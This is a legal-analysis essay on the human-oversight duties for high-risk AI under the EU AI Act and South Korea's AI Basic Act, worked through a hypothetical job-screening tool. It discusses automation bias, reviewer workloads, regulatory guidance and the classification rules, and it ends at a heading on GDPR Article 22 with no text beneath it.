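# Human oversight of high-risk AI in EU and Korean law: what it requires and what it can achieve

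## What human oversight means and when the two laws apply

Human oversight of an AI system means that at least one person supervises the system, usually with the authority to change how it operates or to undo its effects. This working definition comes from *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024). The EU's AI Act requires such oversight for high-risk AI systems, meaning systems used for a purpose listed in Annex III, such as hiring or credit, or forming part of a regulated product under Annex I, such as a medical device. South Korea's AI Basic Act requires it for high-impact AI, meaning AI in a listed field that may significantly affect or endanger life, physical safety or fundamental rights. The Korean Act has applied since 22 January 2026. The EU's high-risk duties have been enacted, but none applies before 2 December 2027.

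In a hypothetical case, an employer receives 10,000 applications for a job and screens them with a tool bought from a software company. The tool recommends whom to reject, and a recruiter confirms each recommendation before the rejection goes out. Future of Privacy Forum's *Comparison of Key Aspects of the South Korea AI Framework Act* shows that Annex III of the EU law includes employment and that the Korean law's high-impact areas include employment screening.

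### Who is who in the hiring case

Under the EU Act, the software company is the provider because it developed the tool and sells it under its own name. The employer is the deployer, defined in the annotated text of artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14* as anyone who uses an AI system under their own authority, except for personal and non-professional purposes. An employer that commissioned a tool and put it into service under its own name would be both provider and deployer. The applicants are affected persons, and both companies' duties exist to protect them.

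Korean law instead places duties on "AI business operators", which are either developing operators (they develop and supply AI) or using operators (they use supplied AI to offer a product or service). A "user" receives an AI product or service and does not bear the operator's duties. Under these definitions alone, the employer could be a using operator, since it uses AI that someone else supplied, or a user, since it receives an AI product. The Ministry of Science and ICT, which administers the Act, classifies the employer as a user. Park (2026) works through the consequences in *Emulating Brussels but Recalibrating in Seoul*, using a similar hiring example that includes a reseller.

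| In the hiring case | EU AI Act | Korean AI Basic Act, as the ministry reads it |
|---|---|---|
| Software company | Provider | Developing operator and using operator |
| Reseller, if there is one | Distributor, with lighter duties | Using operator |
| Employer | Deployer | User, without operator duties |
| Recruiter | Person to whom the deployer assigns oversight | Employee of the user, with no role of their own |
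| Applicant | Affected person, whom the Act protects | Affected person, whom the operator duties do not directly protect |

So on the ministry's reading, the Korean duty of human supervision falls on the software company and the reseller. It does not fall on the company that employs the recruiter, who is the only person in the case who looks at applications. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *S Korea draft decree for AI Basic Act spark backlash* records critics' early complaint that hospitals, banks and hiring companies would not even have to explain their use of AI.

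The ministry wanted to avoid placing a new regulatory burden on the whole economy, so it gave more weight to the words about providing AI products or services than to the words "by use of". Park, a law professor in Seoul who sits on the presidential council for AI strategy, thinks the courts should read the Act the other way. The phrase "using operator" hardly describes a company that develops or resells software, and the legislature modelled the Act on the EU's, which gives deployers duties. A practical objection is that an employer can protect itself through its contract with the software company, while a job applicant has no contract with anyone. The ministry partly concedes this point in its guideline for operators, which recommends considering affected persons when the user is not the person directly affected.

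The guidelines are interpretive and not binding, as Eichen points out in *A window into South Korea's AI Basic Act*, so a court could side with Park. In *Understanding South Korea's New AI Law*, the law firm Littler already advises multinational employers to start checking whether central HR tools that affect Korean staff or applicants bring them under the Act. For now, the ministry's reading matters most in practice because the ministry also enforces the Act. For hiring, the ministry's guideline on what counts as high-impact covers only full automation, so the recruiter's confirmation may take the tool out of that category.

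### In the loop, on the loop, or after the fact

In the case described, the recruiter is a human in the loop because no rejection takes effect until the recruiter acts. The arrangement fixes only this order of events, so the recruiter would still be a human in the loop if the employer allowed two days to review all 10,000 applications. Spending one minute on each would take about 167 hours, or more than four full working weeks.

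The employer could instead let the tool send rejections by itself while the recruiter monitors it and can stop it. The recruiter is then called a human on the loop. The recruiter can notice from the totals that the tool has begun to reject every applicant from one university, but would miss a single misread CV because it does not show up in the totals and nobody opens the file.

A third employer might have no one watching the system and have the recruiter only answer complaints. If the recruiter can reverse a rejection, this still fits the definition of Sterz and colleagues, which includes reversing faulty decisions. But the recruiter hears only from people who complain, and rejected applicants seldom know enough to do so. The interviews may also be over by the time the recruiter reviews a complaint.

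Park argues that the right arrangement depends on the kind of risk. Where AI affects rights, as in hiring or lending, Park prefers a human in the loop and would place the duty on the deployer, who makes the final decision. Where AI affects physical safety, Park prefers a human on the loop and would place the duty on the developer, who can act in an emergency. The argument about rights is persuasive for hiring, where a rejection can usually wait a day. Sterz and colleagues describe a mixed arrangement, in which a support tool sets aside the applicants whose evaluation was obviously fair so that the recruiter has far fewer to review. The recruiter can then read more carefully, but depends on a second tool to choose which applications to read.

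### What oversight is for

Article 14 of the EU Act gives oversight a single aim, to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. In the debate around the law, that aim includes at least three purposes, and an oversight arrangement can serve one while failing another.

The simplest purpose of human oversight is to catch errors. For example, a hiring tool might treat a two-year career break as a lack of experience, and a recruiter might notice and keep the application. Counting the wrong rejections with and without the recruiter would show whether oversight achieves this purpose. Supporters of human review hope that humans are better at judging unusual cases and applying social norms. Critics reply, as Sterz and colleagues report, that firms often buy such systems to improve on human judgement and then appoint the same humans to supervise them.

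Protecting rights and dignity is a different purpose of oversight, and accuracy alone does not achieve it. A hiring tool can accurately reproduce an employer's past choices and still reject women more often than men, if the employer used to do so. Some people also believe that dignity requires a person to consider someone's case before turning it down. They would object even if the tool made 10,000 correct decisions that nobody looked at.

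Another purpose of oversight is accountability, meaning that somebody should be able to answer for the decision. Oversight can fail at this by supplying a person to blame who had no real control. *Don't blame me* (2026) reports an experiment on the oversight of a drone that crashed. Participants who had no meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable, and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash, than those who had one. The experiment measured what people felt, not legal liability, but it gives an employer reason to doubt that a recruiter who signs 10,000 rejections will regard them as their own decisions. According to the paper, the overseer needs understanding and real influence if oversight is meant to prevent ethically bad outcomes, but both may matter less if it is mainly meant to improve performance.

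### Four conditions for effective oversight

Sterz and colleagues treat reducing risk as the main objective of oversight. They argue that an overseer is effective if and only if that person has causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions.

*Causal power* is the ability to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. The recruiter has it if clicking "keep" moves an application to the next round. If the employer's software fills the interview list from the tool's ranking regardless, the button is what the paper calls a pseudo-option, like a stop button that does not work. An unattractive option is still a real one, so a recruiter who can keep an application has causal power even if doing so would irritate the hiring manager.

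Knowing when to use that power takes *epistemic access*, which the paper defines as sufficient knowledge of one's decision situation. The knowledge need not be perfect, but a screen with only a score of 34 out of 100 and a "confirm" button gives the recruiter almost no basis for a decision. The recruiter needs to see the application and the job requirements, have some idea of what the tool weighs and where it tends to fail, and know clearly what an override will do. Sterz and colleagues note that Article 14 refers to interpreting the system's output but never mentions its input. This gap could matter a good deal in hiring, because a tool that has misread a CV can still produce a plausible score from wrong information about the applicant.

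*Self-control* means that the overseer can choose any available course of action and follow through with it. Drugs, severe lack of sleep and boredom can all remove it. The paper's example is a person supervising a fleet of self-driving vehicles, a job so uneventful that a normal person's mind wanders. Reviewing thousands of similar applications in a row may well have the same effect on a recruiter, and the remedy then lies more in the design of the job than in the recruiter's character.

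Finally, the overseer must want to reduce the risk, a condition Sterz and colleagues call *fitting intentions*. In their hiring example, a manager must correct unfairness but also invite only the best candidates. These tasks conflict if the only way to correct unfairness is to invite people who look weaker on paper. Reporting rules can also affect intentions. A recruiter who must write a report after every override, but not after a confirmation, has a reason to confirm. Little in the AI Act directly corresponds to this condition, because the Act regulates conduct rather than motives, though its penalties also encourage risk reduction. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) adopts all four conditions and adds ideas from the psychology of work. Interface designers cannot stop an overseer with bad intentions, but they can make good intentions more likely by making the job satisfying.

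Sterz and colleagues hold that the first three conditions together make a person morally responsible, so they summarize effectiveness as moral responsibility plus fitting intentions. This matters for accountability because, on their view, a recruiter whose overrides have no effect is not morally responsible for the rejections, however many the recruiter has confirmed.

These definitions depend heavily on the words "sufficient" and "fitting". The paper accepts this because a factory robot and an admissions tool need different kinds of oversight, and it treats effectiveness as a matter of degree. It doesn't specify how much is enough in a given setting. An employer can therefore use the four conditions to find out what its recruiter lacks, but it has to count wrong rejections to estimate how many will get through.

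### When the duties apply

The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, but its provisions apply from different dates. The duties for Annex III systems, such as the hiring tool, were due to apply from 2 August 2026. On 19 November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them and tying the new start date to the readiness of supporting measures. Negotiators replaced that mechanism with fixed dates in May 2026, according to A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Parliament and the ministers adopted the text in June, according to Leaseurope's *New application dates high risk AI system rules*. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the old deadline.

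The legislators delayed the high-risk duties because technical standards, guidance and the national authorities were late, and because companies would have faced much higher costs if the duties had started on time (recital 40). The duties, including those on human oversight, now apply from 2 December 2027 to Annex III systems and from 2 August 2028 to Annex I systems. These dates had not changed again by early December 2026. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reported on 24 November that civil society groups were urging EU leaders to back full enforcement.

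A tool already on the market may remain exempt from the high-risk rules for much longer. Under the amended Article 111(2), they apply to a system that was on the market before the relevant date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. A system counts as on the market from the day the first unit of that type and model went on sale. If the software company sells its screening tool in November 2027 and leaves the design unchanged, a private employer could still be using it in 2030 without any oversight duty under the AI Act. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. The employer already has a lighter duty to take measures to support the AI literacy of staff who work with such systems, although it need not guarantee that the recruiter reaches any particular level.

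South Korea's National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act on 26 December 2024. A bill to delay enforcement for three years failed to win support in committee, and the Act took effect on 22 January 2026 as planned. Its duties now bind operators, but the ministry is generally deferring investigations and fines for at least a year, except in cases of serious harm such as loss of life or human rights violations, according to the US International Trade Administration.

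The Korean rules may also change soon. The presidential council has told the ministry to prepare amendments that would protect "affected persons" instead of "users" and divide duties more clearly between developers, distributors and deployers. 안 (2026), in *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건*, counted nine amending bills between 22 June and 3 August 2026, all still pending on 7 August. One would add AI that allocates work and manages staff to the high-impact list. 김 (2026) reported in *AI 입법, 기존 법률 개정 우선…국가AI전략위 3차 전체회의서 확정* that on 6 November the council decided to amend the Basic Act and other existing laws before writing new ones. Ten days later, the lawyer Kang Ji-won still complained that nobody could tell which duties fall on whom, according to 김 (2026) in *어디까지 고영향 AI인가…AI기본법 적용 현장서 혼선*.

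## The EU duties to design for oversight and to assign overseers

The AI Act divides human oversight duties between the provider and the deployer of a high-risk AI system. Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it. Article 26 requires the deployer to choose and equip those people. Article 27 requires some deployers to describe their oversight arrangements in writing, and Article 4 concerns what staff know about AI. In July 2026 the Digital Omnibus replaced Article 4 and slightly changed Article 27, but it did not change the wording of Articles 14 and 26. Of these articles, only Article 4 applies so far.

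### What the provider must build

Article 14(1), in the text on the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk, requires that people be able to oversee the system effectively for as long as it is in use. The provider must make this possible through the design, including "appropriate human-machine interface tools". The Act does not define "effectively", but the word must add something. A list of the day's rejections would let a recruiter watch a hiring tool. To oversee it effectively, the recruiter would also have to be able to find a wrong rejection on that list and undo it. Because Article 14(1) concerns what the design makes possible, a well-designed tool may comply even if the recruiters at one customer never open a candidate's application.

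Article 14(2) describes oversight as a way to reduce risks, "in particular where such risks persist" after the provider has met the Act's other requirements for high-risk systems. Those requirements cover risk management, data, documentation, record-keeping, transparency, accuracy and cybersecurity. Oversight does not replace them, so if the software company trained its tool on one employer's biased choices, it must deal with the bias in the data and may not rely on recruiters alone to notice it. Oversight must also address "reasonably foreseeable misuse". The definition in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up text of the Act, covers uses that depart from the intended purpose but may result from foreseeable human behaviour. For example, a provider can easily foresee that an employer will buy a tool for sorting applications and then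 let the sorting decide who gets an interview.

Under Article 14(3), the provider can build oversight measures into the system, where technically feasible, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. For example, the software company could disable the "confirm" button until the recruiter has opened the application. It could also instruct employers to have a second recruiter check every rejection of an applicant who meets all the formal requirements. It must choose the measures before it sells the tool, when it does not yet know how many applications a given employer receives. The measures must also match the risks, the system's autonomy and the context of use. A tool that sends out rejections by itself needs stronger measures than one that only ranks applications.

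Article 14(4) then lists five abilities that the system must give its overseers. In the hiring case, each depends partly on the software company and partly on the employer.

| Article 14(4) | What the overseer must be able to do | What the software company can supply | What depends on the employer |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) | Understand the system's relevant capacities and limitations, and monitor it for anomalies | A note that the tool often misreads scanned CVs; a chart of daily rejections | Time to look at the chart, and someone to report to |
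| (b) | Remain aware of automation bias | A warning; practice cases with wrong scores | The pace of work, and how managers react to overrides |
| (c) | Interpret the output correctly | An explanation of what a score of 34 measures | A recruiter who knows the job on offer |
| (d) | Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | A "keep" button that moves the application forward | Permission to press it without asking the hiring manager |
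| (e) | Intervene, or stop the system in a safe state | A button that pauses all outgoing rejections | A plan for handling applications while the tool is off |

A hiring tool's score can be hard to interpret. Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026), in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, worked with a bank to turn the Act's requirements into questions for developers of hiring tools. In the typical tool they describe, software extracts the text of the CV and the job description, converts both into lists of numbers and calculates how similar the lists are. Some tools instead ask a large language model for a recommendation. A score of 34 from the first kind of tool measures how closely the CV resembles the job description. A recruiter who mistakes it for a 34 per cent chance that the applicant will do the job well may wrongly reject someone who described the right experience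 in unusual words.

The software company may not fully understand the score either. Many hiring tools run on a general-purpose model from another company, which may keep the details secret. Punzi and colleagues point out that the provider then cannot document the tool's limits properly, and the employer struggles to oversee it. The Act leaves the provider of the finished tool responsible. To help it, Article 25(4), as amended by the Omnibus, requires the provider and its supplier to agree in writing on the information and technical access that the provider needs.

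None of the five abilities requires a person to approve an output before it takes effect. A recruiter who monitors automatic rejections and can stop or reverse them has the abilities described in points (d) and (e). The wording of Article 14 therefore allows a human on the loop as well as a human in the loop, provided that the arrangement suits the risks.

Even this text may apply only in part to some products. A new Article 2(13) requires the Commission to specify, by 2 August 2027, where it will limit the requirements on providers, including Article 14, because the safety law for an Annex I product already protects people at least as well. The Commission cannot limit Article 26 under this provision, so whoever uses such a product would still have to assign competent overseers.

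### What "enabled" and "proportionate" leave open

Article 14(4) requires the provider to supply the system in such a way that overseers "are enabled, as appropriate and proportionate", to use these abilities, but it does not guarantee that they will.

Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, reject a narrow reading of "enabled" under which the provider must only supply the means of oversight. Under that reading, the software company could explain the score, install the "keep" button, add a paragraph on automation bias to the manual, and leave the rest to the employer. Laux and Ruschemeier see a considerable risk that providers will treat the duty on automation bias as a simple duty to notify. They argue that Article 14 makes effectiveness the legal standard, which would mean nothing if nobody checked whether the warnings worked. Their argument is convincing for anything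 the provider could have tested before the sale. If nine out of ten trial users cannot tell what the score means, the explanation has not enabled them to interpret it. The argument is weaker for what happens later in a workplace the provider has never seen.

The word "appropriate" lets the provider adapt the five abilities to the product. A tool that ranks applications once a night hardly needs an emergency stop. An insulin pump needs one, but an abrupt stop could harm the patient, which explains the words "safe state" in point (e). "Proportionate" goes further by letting the provider weigh the benefit of a measure against its burden. The Act does not specify how to weigh them, for example how many wrong rejections would justify redesigning the screen. The provider makes that judgment first, and an authority or a court may disagree years later.

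### Two people for remote biometric identification

Article 14 is much more exact about remote biometric identification, which means identifying people, typically at a distance and without their active involvement, by comparing features such as their faces with a database. Under Article 14(5), the deployer may not act on an identification until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. If a stadium uses such a system to find banned fans, at least two guards must confirm a match before the stadium turns a visitor away. The second guard should check the match independently, because merely agreeing with a colleague is not separate verification.

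This is the only paragraph of Article 14 that requires a human in the loop or specifies how many people are needed. The provider must supply the measures to meet this requirement, for example by making the system withhold an alert until two users have entered their answers.

The two-person rule does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. These areas include some where a mistaken identification does the most harm, for example by leading to a wrongful arrest. Even where the rule is lifted, Articles 5(3) and 26(10) forbid decisions that have an adverse legal effect on a person and rest solely on the output of the police's live or retrospective identification systems. This is a lower standard than two separate confirmations, since the police could argue that one officer's brief look at the match satisfies it.

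### What the deployer must do

The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out the deployer's duties. Article 26(2) requires the employer to assign oversight to natural persons with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". Competence presumably means that the recruiter can judge an application for this job without the tool. Training would cover this tool and its known faults, and authority would let the recruiter keep an application without first persuading the hiring manager. "Support" is the vaguest term. It could include technical help, a colleague to consult and enough time, but the Act lists none of these. Because overseers must be natural persons, the employer cannot assign the task to a second AI system. It can apparently assign all 10,000 applications to very few people, since the Act specifies the qualities overseers need but not how many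 overseers are required.

Under Article 26(1), the employer must also use the tool according to the provider's instructions. If those instructions recommend a second check of certain rejections as an oversight measure, the employer must carry it out. Article 26(3) leaves the employer free to organise its own resources and activities, so it can choose which colleague performs the check, but it cannot drop the check to save money.

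During use, the employer must monitor the tool according to the same instructions. If it has reason to think that the tool may present a risk even when staff follow them, it must inform the provider or distributor and the authority without undue delay, and suspend the tool's use. It must report a serious incident immediately. The definition of a serious incident includes breaches of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, so it could cover a tool's unlawful rejection of people because of their ethnic origin. The duties to report and suspend depend on somebody noticing a problem, and a recruiter who confirms every rejection will rarely give the employer a reason to suspect one. However, the employer must also tell applicants that it uses a high-risk system in decisions about them, and some may then complain.

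Article 27 also requires some deployers to write an assessment of the impact on fundamental rights. These are public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and organisations that use AI to assess creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. A city council that screens job applicants with an AI tool would have to write an assessment before it first used the tool and notify the market surveillance authority of the results, but an ordinary private employer would not. According to the European Commission's *Article 27*, the assessment must cover the people the system is likely to affect, the specific risks to them, how the deployer implements the oversight measures, and what it plans to do if a risk materialises. Since the Omnibus, the council may refer to or include relevant parts of its data protection impact assessment.

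The council must describe its oversight but need not show that it works, so "a trained recruiter confirms each rejection" might be enough. *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments in the EU's AI Act* argues that Article 27 sets a minimum, so national authorities may examine fundamental rights more rigorously before they use a system, whereas the Act fully harmonises providers' duties. If this is right, a council could decide to record how many minutes its recruiter has for each application, but a member state could not impose its own design rules on the software company.

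Article 4 is broader than these duties because it covers every AI system, not just high-risk ones. According to Interface's *An operational framework for AI literacy in the workplace* (2026), it has applied since 2 February 2025 and originally required measures to ensure, as far as possible, "a sufficient level of AI literacy" among staff. Since 27 July 2026, companies have only had to take measures to support the development of that literacy. The European Union explained in recital 8 that it made the change because strict obligations did not suit every kind of company and burdened smaller ones in particular.

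The new wording lets each company decide what its measures contain. *AI literacy*, guidance from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, states that companies need no standardised training, external certificate or AI officer. It still recommends keeping good records, because a lack of AI literacy can count as a breach of a duty of care, especially if it leads to harm.

The softer Article 4 leaves the duties in Article 26 unchanged. From December 2027, an employer that uses a high-risk hiring tool will have to assign oversight to people who have the necessary training. An introductory course on AI might satisfy Article 4 without teaching a recruiter to tell when that particular tool has misread a CV.

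### Automation bias begins partly in the workplace

As far as Laux and Ruschemeier know, Article 14(4)(b) is the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias, in this case automation bias. They found little in the legislative history to explain the choice. The European Parliament had warned, citing experiments, that people might trust AI more than their own judgement, but the final recitals do not include this explanation. The list in Article 14(4) includes none of the other biases that might affect a recruiter.

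Laux and Ruschemeier's main criticism is that the Act mentions automation bias only in the provider's article, although the bias occurs among the deployer's staff. Psychologists understand it mostly as a problem of attention. Its suspected causes include tiredness, personality, poor training, a confusing screen, a heavy workload, complex tasks, the social environment and a lack of accountability for the outcome. The provider controls the screen and the instructions, while the deployer controls the workload and much of the rest. They trace this focus on the provider to the Act's origins in European product safety law, which concentrates on whoever makes the product.

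Laux and Ruschemeier propose to close the gap by interpretation. Article 26 requires deployers to give their overseers the "necessary" training and support, and Article 14 helps to determine what is necessary. Because Article 14 names automation bias, deployers should also have to address the causes of it that they control. Laux and Ruschemeier call this reading possible and plausible, and the text doesn't support a much stronger claim. A deployer could reply that the legislators would have mentioned automation bias in Article 26 too if they had meant deployers to address it.

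Even for providers, the Act requires awareness of automation bias rather than a reduction in it. A lighter workload may reduce the bias without making anyone more aware of it, and a recruiter who can explain the bias may still confirm the system's wrong rejections. Laux and Ruschemeier therefore think providers should have to take effective measures against the bias itself.

Such measures can go too far. A provider that fears a fine might display so many warnings about its own tool that overseers start to reject good advice. In the hiring case, the recruiter would keep many unsuitable applicants, and the employer would pay for pointless interviews. Psychologists use the term "algorithm aversion" for trusting an algorithm less than a person even when the algorithm is more accurate. The Act does not mention this tendency. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that the legislators may have cared more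 about keeping decisions in human hands than about avoiding every human error.

Enforcement would be difficult because awareness is a state of mind. One wrongly confirmed rejection proves little, since the recruiter may have read the application carefully and agreed with the tool. Psychologists usually detect a bias over many decisions and under controlled conditions, and re-enacting a workplace for a court case would be expensive. Laux and Ruschemeier expect experts to examine the conditions of the review instead. These could include what the overseers knew about automation bias and the time stamps of their decisions. Sixty confirmations a few seconds apart would suggest that the recruiter had not read the applications carefully.

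It may also be unclear which outputs were wrong. Laux and Ruschemeier borrow an example in which the provider of a hiring tool sets its own fairness threshold, under which every group's selection rate should be at least 80 per cent of the highest group's rate. The tool selects three out of ten women and four out of ten men. The women's rate is 75 per cent of the men's, so the tool misses the threshold. But selecting one more woman would have made the rates equal, and the employer may reasonably conclude that the selection was fair. EU discrimination law has relied more on context than on such statistics, and the provider's threshold does not bind the recruiter. A court would have to decide what the right outcome was before it could attribute a wrong one to automation bias.

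Laux and Ruschemeier would have preferred a law that covered all the relevant biases and referred to the current state of research. In July 2025 they thought an amendment was unlikely in the near future and placed their hopes in technical standards. The Omnibus amended the Act a year later but left Article 14(4)(b) unchanged.

### How Spain's authority reads Article 14

Spain's AI supervision agency has published a guide that goes through Article 14 paragraph by paragraph and shows how an authority might apply these phrases in practice (AESIA, 2025). The guide grew out of the Spanish regulatory sandbox, where companies try out compliance with the Act together with authorities and experts. It is not binding, and its version of 10 December 2025 predates the Omnibus.

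AESIA's most concrete proposal is a "forced error" mode, in which the system deliberately produces some wrong outputs and the deployer checks whether the overseers notice. In AESIA's example, an insulin system proposes an unsuitable dose based on abnormal blood values, and the doctor must recognise the mistake and enter the right dose. A hiring tool could recommend rejecting an applicant who meets every requirement. The provider supplies the mode, and the deployer uses it before launch and in training. AESIA would confine it to test environments, because a planted error in real use could lead to a wrong decision.

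Testing recruiters with planted errors does much more than a warning in a manual, because the employer learns what share of the errors they catch. A poor result shows that the warning has not worked. But the result depends on the test conditions. A recruiter who expects planted errors and has five minutes for each application may catch mistakes they would miss on an ordinary working day. To find out how well its oversight works in practice, an employer should run the test at its recruiters' normal pace.

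AESIA is also stricter than the wording of Article 14, usually recommending that a person validate each action in high-risk uses, even if there are many. It does not particularly recommend review after the fact, because harm to fundamental rights can be difficult to reverse. The deployer chooses the oversight arrangement, the provider builds the technical mechanism for it, and the system records its proposal and what the person finally did.

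This preference makes the workload more important, because a recruiter who must validate 10,000 rejections instead of a selection of 500 has a twentieth of the time for each one. The two measures that AESIA names against automation bias, forced errors and training, don't give the recruiter more time. AESIA also wants overseers to be aware that the final responsibility lies with the people who interact with the system. That is a heavy burden for recruiters whose employer decides how long they can spend on each application.

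The Commission, too, must issue guidelines on the high-risk requirements. Its Omnibus proposal of November 2025 refers in general terms to further guidance on the Act that is "under preparation". Companies can learn from such guidelines how the Commission understands a word such as "support", but the courts ultimately decide what the word means.

### Who must fix a quota of 60 files an hour?

Suppose the employer tells its recruiter to process 60 applications an hour, or one a minute, so that the 10,000 applications take about 167 hours. If properly comparing a CV with the job requirements takes three minutes, reviewing them all would take 500 hours. The recruiter is competent, has completed the training and may override the tool at any time, but at that pace will probably confirm most rejections after a glance at the score.

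The case is simple if the software company's instructions limit how many applications a recruiter may review per hour. If the limit is 20, the quota breaches the instructions and therefore Article 26(1). The employer must then provide another 333 hours of staff time, for example by hiring two more recruiters for the same period. It can't rely on its freedom to organise its resources, because that freedom covers only how it implements the provider's measures.

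If the manual does not state how long a careful review takes, one could blame the software company. Article 14(3) requires measures that suit the context of use, and every seller of screening software knows that its customers buy it to save time. The company could easily have tested how long a careful review takes and told its customers. It could reply that it does not control the customer's staffing and that a sensible pace varies from job to job. This defence fails if the tool sets the pace, for instance by showing a countdown or moving to the next application automatically, because the fault then lies in the interface, for which Article 14 makes the provider responsible.

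One could also blame the employer, and this seems to me to be the more natural answer.

The employer set the quota and can change it at any time. A person who has a third of the time a task requires lacks the "necessary support" in any ordinary sense of the words, and the interpretation Laux and Ruschemeier propose leads to the same result. The employer's best counterargument is Article 26(3), which leaves it free to organise its own resources, and staffing is the most obvious example of that. But the paragraph grants this freedom for the purpose of implementing oversight, and a quota that prevents the recruiter from reading applications works against that purpose.

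So the employer should have to fix the quota, though no provision directly requires it. An authority would need to rely on the word "support" and show that one minute was too short for these applications. A minute may be enough if, for example, the job requires a pilot's licence and the tool rejects only applicants without one.

The other articles help little. A private employer doesn't have to write an impact assessment under Article 27, and training under Article 4 doesn't slow the work down. National rules or collective agreements might help more. Article 2(11), in the text from Osborne Clarke, allows both to give workers' rights better protection when employers use AI. A union could try to use this to negotiate a maximum number of files per hour. The limit would protect recruiters as workers, and applicants would benefit too.

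### The stronger rule for platform work

Another EU law, the Platform Work Directive (Directive (EU) 2024/2831), addresses staffing directly. It covers digital labour platforms, such as apps that assign deliveries to couriers. Article 10 requires member states to make platforms provide sufficient human resources for effective oversight of automated decisions. If a courier platform had one employee review 60 account suspensions an hour, an authority could ask whether the platform employed enough reviewers, without first arguing that time is a form of support. The authority would still have to decide how many are enough, since the directive gives no number either.

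Article 10 also protects overseers. They need the competence, training and authority to override automated decisions, and the platform may not dismiss, discipline or otherwise mistreat them for doing their job. The AI Act gives the recruiter authority but no comparable protection. A recruiter who keeps more applicants than the hiring manager wants may receive a poor appraisal, and would have to rely on general employment law for a remedy. Fear of such treatment, like extra paperwork after an override, gives overseers a reason to confirm the system's output.

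Platforms must also evaluate the effects of their automated decisions at least every two years and involve workers' representatives in the evaluation. If they find a high risk of discrimination or a violation of rights, they must take steps to prevent such decisions in future, and may have to change the system or stop using it. A human must make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account. The AI Act has no general equivalent for hiring.

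The directive does not protect the recruiter in the hiring case, because the recruiter's employer is not a platform. Even for an overseer who works for a platform, the protection depends on national law. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to transpose the directive, and where a state has not done so, an overseer generally cannot enforce Article 10 directly against a private company.

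## How a human reviewer changes which rules apply

The duties in Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act apply only to high-risk systems. A software company cannot avoid them by having its hiring tool merely recommend while a recruiter decides. Adding a person can, however, avoid the restrictions in two Korean rules and in Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which covers decisions based "solely" on automated processing. An organisation therefore has a reason to add a reviewer even if the reviewer catches no errors. The reviewer may also cost little, since a recruiter who spends ten seconds on each rejection could confirm 10,000 of them in about 28 hours.

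### The AI Act looks at what the tool is for

Under Article 6(2) of the AI Act, a system is high-risk if its provider intends it for a use listed in Annex III, such as analysing and filtering job applications. According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), human involvement has no effect on this classification because it does not change the system's purpose. Article 14 already requires human oversight of high-risk systems, so if having an overseer took a system out of the category, every system that complied with the article would stop being high-risk.

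Commentators read the draft differently. The law-firm blog Data Protection Report concludes that it contains no exemption for a human in the loop. Open Legal Blog Archive (2026) says more cautiously that human involvement does not remove high-risk status "in itself". Some readers also ask whether the person can overturn the output.

The Commission's hiring examples show that a human's power to override a tool's output is not enough to keep the tool from being high-risk. In one example, a tool ranks candidates for recruiters, who may review and override the ranking. The tool is still high-risk because its scores are a primary input for the decision. In another, a tool gives applicants a risk rating after a background check. Human review is formally part of the process, but the tool is high-risk because its ratings heavily influence who advances.

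Human involvement can indirectly help a listed system qualify for the exemption in Article 6(3). The system must meet one of four conditions, and the division of work between people and the system may help the provider show that the system's own task is minor.

| Condition in Article 6(3) | Exempt, in the Commission's view | Not exempt |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Performs a narrow procedural task | Checking an applicant's bar membership against the official register | Scoring or ranking applicants |
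| (b) Improves the result of a completed human activity | Flagging contradictions in a finished assessment | Proposing a substantially different result |
| (c) Detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them | Auditing anonymised past hiring decisions for bias | Evaluating the recruiters' personal characteristics as well |
| (d) Prepares an assessment | Organising CVs in a database that recruiters can search | Recommending whom to reject |

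People still do the evaluating when they use an exempt tool. A tool for searching a CV database may be exempt if the recruiter chooses whom to interview, but not if the tool chooses and the recruiter confirms. Condition (c) also requires "proper human review" before the system's findings may influence or replace a completed assessment, and the Commission takes "proper" to mean meaningful and comprehensive. The Commission wants all four conditions read narrowly, but a provider that meets one of them does not also have to prove that its system is harmless.

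Article 6(3) never exempts a system that profiles people, meaning that it automatically processes personal data to evaluate personal aspects such as performance at work. The tool in the hiring case does this when it scores an applicant's suitability, so it is not exempt. The software company cannot avoid this by selling a CV reader and a scoring module separately but configuring them to work together, because the European Commission would classify the combination as a single system.

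The provider still makes the first assessment. To use an exemption, it must document its reasons and register the system in an EU database. An authority can later reclassify the system, and can fine a provider that misclassified it to get around the rules. Unless the system is reclassified, none of the high-risk duties apply to it, so the employer would not have to assign an overseer. The AI Act therefore gives providers a reason to describe a tool as doing less than it does. The European Commission notes in the general part of the draft that excluding high-risk uses in the terms of service does not help a company whose sales material promotes them.

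The European Commission published the draft on 19 May 2026, and no final version had appeared by early December. According to Secure Privacy, a compliance company, the Commission extended the consultation to 23 July and said it would adopt the final text by the end of the year. Before the original June deadline was extended, *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act*, by the law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte, had said there was no formal timetable. Even the final guidelines will not bind the courts. The main point about human involvement is unlikely to change, though, because it follows from the wording of Article 6(2), which refers to uses and does not mention who takes the final decision.

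### Article 22 of the GDPR depends on the word "solely"

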